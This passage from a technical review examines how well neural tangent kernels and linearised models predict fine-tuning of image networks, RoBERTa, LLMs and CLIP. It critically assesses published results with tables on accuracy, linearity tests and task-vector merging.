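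Wei and colleagues compared GCV with the measured test error on five combinations of network and dataset, across many training-set sizes and penalties. More than 90% of the estimates were within 0.09 of the measured squared error, in both absolute and relative terms. On this scale, always predicting zero gives an error of at most 1. The correlation between GCV's estimates and the measured errors ranged from 0.979 to 0.999, compared with 0.08 to 0.98 for estimates that used only the eigenvalues.

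A third forecast used the length of the solution vector, which many theoretical bounds treat as a measure of complexity. Its correlations had the wrong sign, ranging from −0.48 to −0.79. For a randomly initialised ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST, the length grew faster than the square root of the number of training images, even as the test error fell. That length is also how far the linear model's weights move from their starting point, which fits the earlier finding that networks stay closer to linear on small training sets.

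GCV predicts the squared error of kernel regression, not the accuracy of a fine-tuned network. On CIFAR-100, the kernel model with the lowest squared error misclassified 19.9% of test images, slightly more than the 19.0% in the main results and 4 percentage points more than fine-tuning. GCV could therefore predict the kernel's error accurately and still be a poor guide to how well fine-tuning would do.

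### Choosing which network to fine-tune

Other researchers have used the kernel to predict fine-tuning. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues use its eigenvalues to guide choices in fine-tuning language models. For images, Deshpande, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning*, used the kernel to choose among 30 networks pretrained on eight datasets, from satellite photographs to company logos.

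Their label-gradient score for a two-class task is yᵀKy, where y lists the labels as +1 or −1. It is high when images with the same label have similar gradient features. With the two-example matrix above, the labels (1, 1) score 6 and the labels (1, −1) score 2. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the same measure of alignment, apart from its scale, for randomly initialised networks. Deshpande and colleagues normalise it so that larger gradients alone do not raise a network's score. They use only the gradients of the last convolutional layer and at most 25 images per class.

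The label-feature score replaces the gradients with last-layer activations, so it measures alignment with the linear probe's kernel. Both scores found the best of the 30 networks in fewer than seven trials on average, compared with 15.5 for trying them in random order.

The costs below are multiples of the cost of fine-tuning one ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-101 on the full training set.

| Method | Scoring all 30 networks | Fine-tuning the top three | Total |
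|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune every network | – | – | 48.2 |
| Label-gradient score | 8.65 | 3.89 | 12.5 |
| Label-feature score | 0.41 | 5.15 | 5.6 |
| LEEP | 0.02 | 5.01 | 5.0 |

LEEP is an earlier score that compares the pretrained network's predictions with the new labels, without linearisation. It was about as good at finding the best network as the two kernel-based scores and took less computation. The label-feature score had the highest rank correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning, so gradients gave no clear advantage over activations. Another earlier method, Feature Metrics, selected better networks than the label-feature score when the full training set was available, but did worse with little data.

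The theoretical case for the scores is also weak. It uses a bound on test error proved for wide networks with random weights. Deshpande and colleagues say the bound may be vacuous for the networks they study, and they use it only as a heuristic.

### Forecasting how long fine-tuning takes

Zancato, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Training Time Without Training*, used the kernel to predict how many steps fine-tuning needs. With squared loss, the formula that describes the training of a very wide network also gives the linearised model's loss at any point in training.

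Cross-entropy has no such formula, so Zancato and colleagues simulate the linear model's outputs numerically and add a noise term for the random choice of batches. They shrink the gradient features with random projections, which makes the kernel twice as fast to compute and the stored features 100 times smaller.

"Predicting Training Time Without Training" tested its method on ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, pretrained on ImageNet. Each task had five classes and at most 150 images per class, and fine-tuning ran for 150 steps. The paper defined training time as the number of steps until the loss came within a chosen margin of its final value. The forecast was within 13% of the real time in 95% of cases with gradient descent on the whole training set, and within 20% with random batches. Forecasting was 30 to 45 times faster than training.

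The forecasts were worse at high learning rates. With a margin of 1%, they were off by 5 to 10 steps at low learning rates and by 6 to 21 steps at a rate of 0.005. On aircraft, the error rose from 5 to 21 steps. Errors were consistently higher on a dataset of surface textures. Zancato and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's distance from ImageNet, since the features probably have to change more. Larger training sets and smaller batches raised the error slightly. Updating the batch-normalisation statistics during training and using data augmentation also made the linear approximation less accurate.

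With cross-entropy, the predicted loss curve sometimes differed visibly from the real one near the end of training, even when the forecast time was accurate. An accurate time requires only that the two curves level off at a similar rate, so these forecasts are weaker evidence of linear training than they appear. They also come from tasks with at most 750 images.

Zancato and colleagues also compared the linear model directly with the real network. It predicted the network's outputs on the training images well throughout training, but its weights could differ substantially from the network's. If fine-tuning had been exactly linear, the weights would have matched too.

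## Language models compared with their tangent kernels

A language model can often partly solve a new classification task before any fine-tuning if the task is written as a sentence with a missing word. Fine-tuning then needs to change the model only slightly, so a linear approximation might work better for language tasks than for classifying images of aircraft and cars, where linearised image models did worst. Malladi and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks, measuring how accurate the kernel was and how linear the fine-tuning was.

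### Fourteen tasks with a small model

The model was RoBERTa-base. Eight of the tasks use a single text and six use a pair. The training sets had 16 or 64 examples per class. The researchers drew five random training sets for each task and averaged the results. They chose the learning rate and other settings on a separate validation set of the same size.

They computed the kernel over all the logits instead of computing it for one logit and sharing it between the classes. TREC has six classes, so its 384 training examples gave a matrix with 2,304 rows. They also added the pretrained model's output to the kernel's prediction, with a weight chosen on the validation set.

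The table gives scores in per cent with 64 examples per class, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. The scores for MRPC and QQP are F1, which penalises both missed paraphrases and false alarms. The other scores are accuracies.

| Task | What the model decides | Fine-tuning, SGD | NTK | Fine-tuning, Adam | Sign kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment, 2 classes | 89.7 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
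| SST-5 | sentiment, 5 classes | 45.8 | 46.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| MR | sentiment of film reviews | 85.6 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 85.6 |
| CR | sentiment of product reviews | 94.3 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.9 |
| MPQA | positive or negative opinion | 84.8 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 79.0 |
| Subj | subjective or objective | 92.9 | 91.4 | 92.7 | 92.4 |
| TREC | type of question | 93.2 | 77.8 | 92.6 | 82.0 |
| AG News | news topic | 86.8 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 85.9 |
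| MNLI | entailment, 3 classes | 68.7 | 60.4 | 67.9 | 60.8 |
| SNLI | entailment, 3 classes | 77.3 | 65.5 | 76.9 | 64.1 |
| QNLI | whether a passage answers a question | 72.8 | 67.3 | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| RTE | entailment, 2 classes | 68.9 | 66.5 | 67.3 | 63.8 |
| MRPC | paraphrase | 82.8 | 79.2 | 80.9 | 77.4 |
| QQP | duplicate questions | 69.2 | 66.4 | 69.8 | 63.7 |

With SGD, the kernel came within 3 points of fine-tuning on eight tasks and scored slightly higher on SST-5 and MR. It was 8 to 15 points behind on MNLI, SNLI and TREC. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the kernel sometimes scores higher because its coefficients can reduce the influence of unusual examples, while fine-tuning follows noisy gradients.

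### The kernel that stands in for Adam

Most people fine-tune language models with Adam, which the ordinary NTK does not describe. The last column of the table therefore uses a kernel for SignGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient component and resembles Adam early in training. This substitution seems reasonable for these tasks, since fine-tuning with SignGD on 64 examples per class scored 84.1 on MRPC and 66.4 on RTE, compared with 80.9 and 67.3 for Adam.

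The kernel derived from the theory takes the signs of only one input's gradient features, so it is asymmetric and ordinary kernel regression does not apply. Malladi and colleagues therefore also tried a symmetric version that takes the signs of both inputs' features. It equals the number of weights whose derivatives have the same sign for both inputs, minus the number whose derivatives have opposite signs.

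The asymmetric and symmetric kernels scored about the same on most tasks, but on TREC the asymmetric kernel reached only 21.0%, close to guessing among six classes, while the symmetric one reached 82.0%. Malladi and colleagues attribute such failures to the unusual method needed to solve the regression with the asymmetric kernel. The table gives results for the symmetric kernel, which was on average 4.2 points behind Adam. The ordinary NTK was 4.0 points behind SGD.

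### Three tests and their thresholds

Malladi and colleagues say that fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour if it passes three tests:

- **Accuracy:** the kernel reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's score.
- **Linearisation:** post-hoc linearisation recovers at least 50% of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- **Fixed features:** the entries of the kernel matrix change during fine-tuning by less than 2.0 on average, relative to their size.

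They set these thresholds by hand, for ease of presentation, and urge readers to look at the scores themselves.

By the paper's count, the kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those 12 showed kernel behaviour. The number of tasks solved depends on the criterion. The paper also reports that the kernel came within 10% of fine-tuning at both training sizes on 10 tasks. On the 64-example averages for SGD, 11 tasks meet that 10% threshold. TREC, MNLI and SNLI miss it, with the kernel at 83%, 88% and 85% of the fine-tuned score.

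The thresholds are also loose. On CR the pretrained model scores 86.2% before fine-tuning, which is more than 90% of the fine-tuned model's 94.3%, so a kernel that did not improve on the pretrained model would pass the accuracy test. The toy function f = a·b·x² with target 8 would pass all three tests, although its gradient features grow by 41% during training.

The scores behind the linearisation test are more informative, and the next table gives them for seven tasks, using Adam and 64 examples per class. The last two columns show how much of fine-tuning's improvement over the pretrained model each linear method achieved.

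| Task | Pretrained, no training | Post-hoc linearisation | Fine-tuning | Share of gain, post-hoc | Share of gain, sign kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 86.2 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 104% | 103% |
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 93% | 98% |
| MR | 71.9 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 93% | 97% |
| SST-5 | 32.6 | 42.9 | 48.5 | 65% | 104% |
| QNLI | 51.2 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 40% | 62% |
| MNLI | 48.1 | 55.1 | 67.9 | 35% | 64% |
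| SNLI | 49.8 | 56.9 | 76.9 | 26% | 53% |

On the two-class sentiment tasks, the weight change from fine-tuning works almost as well in the linearised model as in the real one. On the bottom three tasks it does not, although the kernel still recovers more than half of the gain. Training a linear model directly therefore works better than linearising the fine-tuned weights afterwards, as it does for CLIP. With only 16 examples per class, linearising afterwards scored 43.6% on MNLI, below the pretrained model's 48.1%.

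Malladi and colleagues write that linearisation holds for every task the kernel can solve. Their QNLI result with Adam contradicts this. The kernel reached 88% to 92% of the fine-tuned score on QNLI, depending on the optimiser, but post-hoc linearisation with Adam recovered on average only 40% of the gain from fine-tuning. They acknowledge elsewhere that QNLI and RTE show the property only weakly.

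Almost every task passed the fixed-features test. On SNLI the average relative change in the kernel was 0.75 with SGD and 64 examples per class, not much more than the 0.66 on SST-2. But the kernel matched fine-tuning on SST-2 and scored 12 points lower than fine-tuning on SNLI. An average over all pairs of inputs can miss a change concentrated along the direction of the labels, and in networks trained from a random start the kernel changes mostly in that direction. A small average change is therefore weak evidence that the features stayed fixed.

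### What the prompt contributes

All the scores above come from prompt-based fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues also tried standard fine-tuning, with a new head that they first trained as a linear probe. The table compares the two formats using SGD and 64 examples per class.

| Task | Standard: fine-tuning | Standard: kernel | Prompt: fine-tuning | Prompt: kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 85.6 | 77.7 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
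| CR | 92.7 | 82.6 | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| QNLI | 65.4 | 54.4 | 72.8 | 67.3 |
| RTE | 53.6 | 50.0 | 68.9 | 66.5 |
| AG News | 86.8 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| TREC | 86.8 | 81.9 | 93.2 | 77.8 |

The prompt cut the kernel's shortfall from 7.9 points to 0.5 on SST-2 and from 10.1 to 0.6 on CR. The largest shortfall without a prompt was 16 points, on QQP, but this figure is less reliable because the kernel's score had a standard deviation of 19 across training sets.

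Malladi and colleagues say that kernels computed with a prompt consistently do better than kernels without one. TREC is an exception, as its kernel scored higher without the prompt at every training size, by 2.7 points with 16 examples per class, 4.1 with 64 and 5.1 with 512. The TREC prompt improved fine-tuning at the two smaller sizes and made no difference with 512 examples per class.

With more data, the prompt matters little for fine-tuning but still matters for the kernel. With 512 examples per class on SST-2, fine-tuning scored 92.0% with the prompt and 91.4% without it, while the kernel scored 91.0% and 85.9%. On MNLI, removing the prompt again changed the fine-tuning score by only 0.6 points but lowered the kernel's from 67.4% to 57.6%. Full fine-tuning can apparently learn from the data what the prompt would have supplied, which a model with fixed gradient features cannot do.

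How closely the kernel matches fine-tuning also depends on the prompt's wording. With 16 examples per class, the researchers removed "It was" from the prompt, leaving the review followed by a blank, and kept the same two answer words. Fine-tuning accuracy on SST-2 barely changed, from 89.0% to 88.1%, but the kernel's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 78.3%. With prompts from an automatic search, the kernel again stayed close to fine-tuning.

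These comparisons are consistent with the theorem that fine-tuning is linear when a wide pretrained model has almost solved the task, since an unnatural prompt makes the starting model worse. But they equally support the weaker conclusion that a good prompt gives the gradient features more information about the task. This would help any linear model, whether or not fine-tuning is linear.

### Entailment

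An entailment task is to decide whether one text follows from another. MNLI and SNLI add a third answer for pairs where the second text neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. The prompt puts a question mark, a blank and a comma between the two texts, and the answers are "Yes", "Maybe" and "No".

Malladi and colleagues think that the kernel fails where the prompt is awkward. Putting "Maybe" between the two texts often produces an ungrammatical sentence. In QNLI, the first text is often a question that has no yes-or-no answer. The TREC prompt is only a blank and a colon in front of the question. The MPQA prompt, "It was ___", suits a full sentence, but the examples are often only one or two words long. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the results, and their comparison of prompts did not include MNLI, SNLI, TREC or MPQA.

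The pretrained model's starting scores fit badly with the explanation that a good start makes fine-tuning linear. On MNLI and SNLI, the model starts at 48% and 50%, well above the 33% expected from guessing, but the kernel falls far short of fine-tuning. On RTE, the model starts at 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, yet the kernel reaches 97% of the fine-tuned score. Malladi and colleagues say the results point to "a deeper mystery" about fine-tuning on entailment.

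The differences between tasks may depend partly on how much the model has to learn. With 64 examples per class, fine-tuning improves the pretrained model by 27 points on SNLI but only 14 on RTE. In the toy example, the linear model's error grew with the square of the required change, and a similar effect could explain why the tasks with large gains are less linear. It would not explain why the kernel did well on SST-5, where the gain was 16 points, but failed on MNLI, where the gain was 20.

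### More training data

The kernel generally falls further behind fine-tuning as the training set grows. Averaged over all tasks except TREC, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning with SGD and a prompt was 2.3 points with 16 examples per class, 3.1 with 64 and 4.1 with 512. It grew from 0.5 to 3.6 to 8.5 points on MRPC, and from 6.2 to 8.3 to 11.0 on MNLI. On TREC, where the kernel started far behind, the gap fell from 24 points to 9.

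This agrees with the results for networks trained from a random start, where linear models did best on small training sets. Even 512 examples per class is a small fraction of these datasets. MNLI has about 393,000 training examples, and people who have them would normally use them. The close matches at 16 and 64 examples are therefore evidence about few-shot fine-tuning, and the trend suggests the kernel would do worse relative to fine-tuning on the full datasets.

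### A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested their penalty on RoBERTa-base with LoRA, using the ordinary training sets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The table shows the SST-2 results for eight values of the penalty strength λ. The gap is the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearised models, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predicted probabilities.

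| λ | Distance the weights moved | Gap to the linear model | Divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 0.58 | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 0.56 | 93.0% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 0.55 | 92.8% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 2.96 | 0.52 | 92.4% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 0.48 | 91.5% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

The weights move less as the penalty λ increases, as the theory requires, but the gap to the linear model does not shrink steadily. On SST-2, a weak penalty of λ = 0.1 raises the gap from 2.79 to 3.40, and the gap stays above its unpenalised value until λ is somewhere between 2 and 5. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues summarise the sweep as showing that a stronger penalty brings the two models closer, but on SST-2 this is true only for λ of 0.1 and above. On CoLA the gap also moves up and down, and it is larger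 at λ = 5 (1.39) than at λ = 0.1 (1.28).

The penalty increases linearity only a little relative to the accuracy lost. At λ = 50 the weights move less than an eighth as far as without a penalty, but the gap falls by only 39%, and accuracy drops by 2.3 points. At λ = 10 the gap falls by 17% and accuracy by 0.4 points. The setting with the best accuracy, 93.0%, has a larger gap than training without a penalty. The differences in accuracy are small, since 1.4 points is about 12 of the 872 test sentences in SST-2.

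The divergences are easier to interpret than the distances between outputs. If the divergence of 0.54 is an average per example, it is about what results when the fine-tuned model gives an answer a probability of 99% and the linear model gives it 55%. So the two models can make quite different predictions even without a penalty. The sweep includes accuracy only for the fine-tuned model, so it does not show whether the linear model's predictions were worse or just less confident.

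### The condition number as a forecast

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also propose using the kernel before training to predict how well fine-tuning will go. They take 32 training examples, compute the kernel of the LoRA weights, and calculate its regularised condition number:

κ = (λ_max + σ) / (λ_min + σ), with σ = 0.0001

Here λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. A low κ should mean a low loss. On four tasks, calculating κ took 33 to 245 seconds, while fine-tuning took 187 to 46,096 seconds.

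The hope is that the condition number κ can help to choose which layers to train. The researchers tried four choices of layers and weight matrices on each task, and accuracy hardly varied even though the condition numbers varied enormously.

| Task | Lowest and highest κ | Lowest and highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 2,320 and 11,618 | 73.15% and 73.44% |
| SST-2 | 451 and 6,792 | 82.68% and 83.60% |
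| Yelp reviews | 39 and 4,167 | 88.20% and 88.24% |
| IMDb reviews | 9.6 and 5,899 | 89.49% and 89.56% |

On IMDb, κ changes by a factor of about 600 and accuracy by 0.07 points. The four choices on SST-2 fall in the predicted order, but the best classifies only eight more test sentences correctly than the worst. On the other tasks, the order of κ does not match the order of accuracy.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues respond that κ is comparable only when the number and type of trained weights are the same, because σ should change with the complexity of the model. That still allows comparisons between tasks, where κ tracks accuracy better. With key matrices trained in three layers, κ was 2,320 for CoLA, 451 for SST-2, 39 for Yelp and 9.6 for IMDb, and accuracy rose as κ fell. With one exception, the pattern is similar for OPT-125M, a language model that predicts the next word. But a person with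 a task to solve cannot switch to an easier one, so ranking tasks is much less useful than ranking choices of layers.

The theory behind κ is also thin. Their theorem bounds the training error of kernel regression:

(σ‖Y‖ / (σ + λ_max))² ≤ training error ≤ (σ‖Y‖ / (σ + λ_min))²

In the experiments, λ_min is almost always close to zero, so the upper bound is about ‖Y‖², the error of predicting zero. The lower bound is about ‖Y‖²/κ². If κ is 40, the training error can be anywhere from ‖Y‖²/1,600 to ‖Y‖². A larger κ only reduces the lower bound, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a higher error. With λ_min near zero, κ also depends almost entirely on the largest eigenvalue.

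It also leaves out the labels. Generalised cross-validation uses the labels and worked well on image networks, and it would need little extra computation here because the kernel is already available.

### Models with eight billion weights

RoBERTa-base is very small by current standards. Evidence on larger models comes from studies that use the kernel for another purpose and also check one aspect of it.

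Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tracked the kernels of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B during LoRA fine-tuning to judge the sentiment of financial texts. The kernel matrix changed in size but hardly in direction, and its cosine similarity to the initial matrix stayed above 0.99. This is a kernel distance of less than 0.01 on the scale that Fort and colleagues used for image networks.

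If the kernel changes only in scale during training, the outputs under gradient flow follow the same path as with the starting kernel, only faster or slower. Such a change does not harm the starting kernel's predictions. The toy kernel changed in this way, yet post-hoc linearisation still fell short of full fine-tuning. A stable kernel direction is therefore evidence that a kernel model is accurate, but not that the weight change is small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

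A cosine similarity of 0.99 can also hide large changes in how fast the network learns a task. Wang and colleagues prove that, at this value, the deviation from fixed-kernel training is at most about 14% of the kernel's overall size, but that size comes mostly from the largest eigenvalues, which may have little to do with the task. Suppose a kernel has eigenvalues of 100 and 1, the labels lie along the second direction, and training raises the second eigenvalue to 5. The network now learns the labels five times as fast, but the cosine similarity is still 0.999.

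One study uses the kernel at the starting weights to find general training data that resembles a small set of specialist examples in medicine, finance, law or psychology. Adding the selected data raised the average score of the Llama model by 8.7 points and the Qwen model by 5.1, compared with 0.8 and 0.9 from the specialist examples alone. This shows that gradient features at the starting weights are useful for choosing data. It does not test linearity, because similar gradients can indicate useful data even if the gradients later change.

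The eigenvalue example is realistic for language models. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, measured the kernel's effective rank, the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest. It was between 1.5 and 5.2 for RoBERTa-base, SmolLM2-135M and LLaMA-3-8B at every token position and dataset size they tried, so the largest eigenvalue accounts for 19% to 67% of the total. For such a kernel, cosine similarity mostly measures whether one or a few directions have stayed the same.

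Even when the effective rank is low, the remaining directions may be useful. For RoBERTa-base with 500 examples, it took between 215 and 340 eigenvectors to cover 95% of the sum of the eigenvalues.

Kowsher and Chen use the kernel to decide which token positions need gradients during training, which saves memory. To justify the linear approximation, they report that fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B moved the weights by less than 0.011 on average in every group of parameters. This is limited evidence, because a small average can hide large changes in a few weights that matter. In the earlier example of 10,000 copies of a·b, where pretraining had concentrated everything in one copy, the 20,000 weights moved by 0.0005 on average and the linear model was still off by 25%. The accuracy of the approximation depends on how the output changes, which weight drift does not measure.

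Kowsher and Chen's theory also predicts that in models that read from left to right, training through the last position alone can reach every prediction that training through all positions can. In their experiments, training needed far more positions. In full fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning, using the last 10 positions gave an average accuracy of 39.9%, the last 100 gave 79.0% and the last 300 gave 83.4%, compared with 82.9% for all positions. Kowsher and Chen attribute the difference to stable optimisation, and say they use the kernel to guide design, not as an exact description of training. A simpler reason may be that the theorem assumes one label per example, whereas a worked solution has a target at every token, so training on the last 10 leaves most of it unsupervised.

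*Curvature-Guided LoRA* derives a training method from the linear approximation. In the linearised model with squared loss, full fine-tuning corrects the part of the initial error that lies in the span of the gradient features. LoRA trains fewer weights, so its gradient features span fewer directions and it leaves some of that error uncorrected. The method chooses starting values for LoRA's two matrices that minimise this remaining error, using the K-FAC approximation of the curvature. It converges faster and scores higher than earlier versions of LoRA on standard language benchmarks.

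Those gains do not show that fine-tuning is linear, because a better starting point can help even if training later departs from the linear approximation. The paper represents the effect of small weight changes with a linear formula, which fits poorly with its motivating argument that such changes can produce large differences in the loss in highly non-linear models such as language models.

### Generation and preference training

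The accuracy comparisons in this section come from a model with 125 million weights choosing between at most six answers. Malladi and colleagues name this as a limitation, along with the amount of computation the kernel requires. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested GPT-2 and OPT-125M as well as RoBERTa-base, but only on classification. Neither group studied text generation or preference training, which makes a model more likely to give answers that people prefer.

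The full kernel matrix is very large for generation, because every token of every answer has a logit for each item in the vocabulary. With 100 answers of 100 tokens each and a vocabulary of 128,000, it would have 1.28 billion rows. Wang and colleagues avoid building this matrix by using the summed-logit shortcut that Mohamadi and colleagues studied. They found that the gradients of different outputs are almost at right angles, with a similarity below 0.02. But there are so many pairs of outputs that the shortcut is accurate only if their small contributions mostly cancel.

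Checking linearity directly takes much less computation than calculating the kernel. Post-hoc linearisation needs one modified forward pass for each test input and a second copy of the weights, which takes up about 16 GB in half precision for a model with eight billion weights. The test that separated SST-2 from SNLI on RoBERTa-base is therefore feasible for models of this size.

Generation is also a stricter test of the linearised model than classification. A classifier can get the probabilities wrong and still choose the right label. When a model writes text, each token depends on the previous ones, so small differences accumulate. If the linearised model chose the same token as the fine-tuned model 99% of the time, the two would write the same 100-token answer only about 37% of the time. Preference training has a related problem. It often compares the probabilities of whole answers, so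 the linearised model's errors at each token can add up.

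## Whether ordinary fine-tuning stays close to the linear model

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that full fine-tuning of CLIP left the linear regime, even though CLIP should be a favourable case for linear fine-tuning. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, so it can attempt a new task without a new head. Adding a new head was what broke the condition in Malladi and colleagues' theorem.

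### Post-hoc linearisation of CLIP

The experiments used three versions of CLIP's image encoder. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 each have about 87 million weights but divide an image into patches 32 and 16 pixels wide, respectively. ViT-L/14 has 304 million weights. Each encoder was fine-tuned on eight classification tasks, including car models, textures, satellite images, traffic signs and handwritten digits, with the text encoder frozen. The results were compared with post-hoc linearisation and with linearised fine-tuning at the same settings.

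The single-task accuracies were published only as plots, but each method's average can be estimated by dividing its accuracy after merging the eight tasks by the fraction of single-task accuracy it retained.

| Single-task accuracy (estimated) | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no training (measured) | 48% | 55% | 64% |
| Full fine-tuning | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 90% | 95% | 95% |
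| Post-hoc linearisation | 70% | 76% | 84% |
| Share of fine-tuning's gain kept post hoc | 47% | 54% | 61% |

These estimates are probably off by a point or two. The same division gives 91.4% for Sommariva and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT-B/32 models, but they report 92.8%. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report that full fine-tuning was always the most accurate, so the linearised ViT-B/16's apparent lead is an estimation error.

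Post-hoc linearisation lowered accuracy by about 24, 18 and 12 points, far more than the likely error. Training the linearised model directly recovered most of the loss. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, measured a somewhat larger remaining gap for ViT-B/32, with accuracy over six tasks of 87.5% for the linearised model and 93.8% for full fine-tuning. Neither group tuned the training settings for the linearised model. Sommariva and colleagues use a learning rate 30 times higher for one method that trains linearised models, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

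ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 would pass Malladi and colleagues' 50% test for linearisation, although the linear model gives up 12 to 18 points of accuracy.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks with model size because each weight has to move less in a model with more weights. That cannot explain why the gap shrinks from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16, which have almost the same number of weights. The gap may also shrink because the more accurate pretrained models have less to learn. In the toy example f = a·b·x², a smaller change in output was enough to reduce the linear model's error. The linear model's share of the gain from fine-tuning rises more modestly with size, from 47% to 61%.

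An inexact linear approximation can still be useful. In *Neural Lineage*, Yu and Wang (2024) use post-hoc linearisation to identify which pretrained model a network came from. They linearise each candidate, apply the difference between its weights and the network's, and choose the candidate whose linearised outputs are closest to the network's. They multiply the first-order term by an adjustable factor because not every model fits NTK theory.

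### Two different solutions to the same task

Full fine-tuning does not find the linear solution, even though the linearised model can solve these tasks, because each kind of training only has to make its own model fit the data.

When the toy example starts from a = b = 0.2, linearised fine-tuning moves both weights to 1.2 to raise the output from 0.04 to 0.44. Full fine-tuning reaches the same output with both weights at 0.66, because the derivatives more than triple along the way. In the linearised model, weights of 0.66 give an output of only 0.23.

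Hidekel and Raviv measured how fine-tuning changes the derivatives in CLIP. They took a model fine-tuned on task A, added a fifth of the weight change from task B, and recorded how the outputs on task A's images changed. They then predicted this change twice, once with derivatives taken at the fine-tuned weights and once with derivatives taken at the pretrained weights. If fine-tuning had left the derivatives unchanged, the two predictions would be identical. The table gives the cosine similarity between each prediction and the actual change.

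| Model | Derivatives at fine-tuned weights | Derivatives at pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa-base, LoRA | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-410M, LoRA | 0.92 | 0.23–0.68 |
| Pythia-1.4B, LoRA | 0.97–0.98 | 0.53–0.54 |

In all three CLIP models, the pretrained derivatives were almost useless for predicting the effect of another task's weight change, and the largest model was no better than the others. This does not contradict the trend in post-hoc linearisation, which concerns the model's own weight change, but it counts against the idea that the larger model's features stay fixed.

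The predicted effect of task B's weight change had turned by 45 degrees after about 16 of the 2,000 training steps. The rotation levelled off by step 50, when the weights had moved only a fifth of their final distance. The size of the effect hardly changed, so a measure of the kernel's size would probably not detect the rotation. The predicted effects of weight changes in random directions turned just as fast, which suggests that the gradient features changed generally and not only in the directions that matter for other tasks.

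The forecast failed because the derivatives were taken back along the path of fine-tuning, not because they were taken far from the fine-tuned weights. Hidekel and Raviv also took derivatives at points as far from the fine-tuned weights as the pretrained weights are, but in random directions, and the forecasts were almost as good as at the fine-tuned weights (0.945 against 0.949).

The results for Pythia, a family of text-generating models, are closer to linear. Hidekel and Raviv say that the derivatives at the pretrained weights keep some signal in language models, and connect this to the work of Malladi and colleagues. But RoBERTa-base, which Malladi and colleagues studied, has a value as low as CLIP's. Hidekel and Raviv trained it for 1,000 batches of 32 examples, whereas the kernel came closest to fine-tuning with 16 or 64 examples per class, so their training may have moved the weights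 further from their starting values. The language results are pilots, each based on one fine-tuning run.

### What linearity gives to merging

The weight changes that task arithmetic adds together are called task vectors, written τ. Subtracting a task's vector can make a model forget that task. In the linearised model, the effect of adding two vectors is exactly the sum of their separate effects:

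f_lin(x; w₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · τ₁ + ∇f(x; w₀) · τ₂

In a real network, task vectors also interact. In the toy example with a = b = 2 and x = 1, suppose one task vector raises a by 1 and the other raises b by 1. Each raises the output by 2 on its own, but together they raise it by 5. Testing the two models separately would not reveal the extra 1, which comes from the interaction.

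Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues merged the eight tasks by adding their vectors and multiplying the sum by one scale, which they chose separately for each method on held-out data. The table gives average accuracy over the eight tasks, with the percentage of single-task accuracy that the merged model kept in brackets.

| Merged accuracy, % | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
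| Full fine-tuning | 71.4 (76.5) | 75.5 (80.0) | 85.1 (88.8) |
| Post-hoc linearisation | 57.1 (81.9) | 65.0 (85.2) | 75.2 (90.0) |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 76.5 (85.4) | 81.3 (86.0) | 88.5 (93.5) |

Linearised fine-tuning gave the best merged model at every size, by 3.4 to 5.8 points. Post-hoc linearisation kept a larger share of its single-task accuracy after merging than full fine-tuning did, but its single-task accuracy was much lower.

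To make a model forget a task, the researchers subtracted the task's vector at the scale that most reduced accuracy on that task while keeping at least 95% of the pretrained model's accuracy on ImageNet. Lower accuracy on the forgotten task is better.

| Accuracy on the forgotten task, % | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 24.0 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
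| Post-hoc linearisation | 14.8 | 10.8 | 12.1 |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 10.9 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

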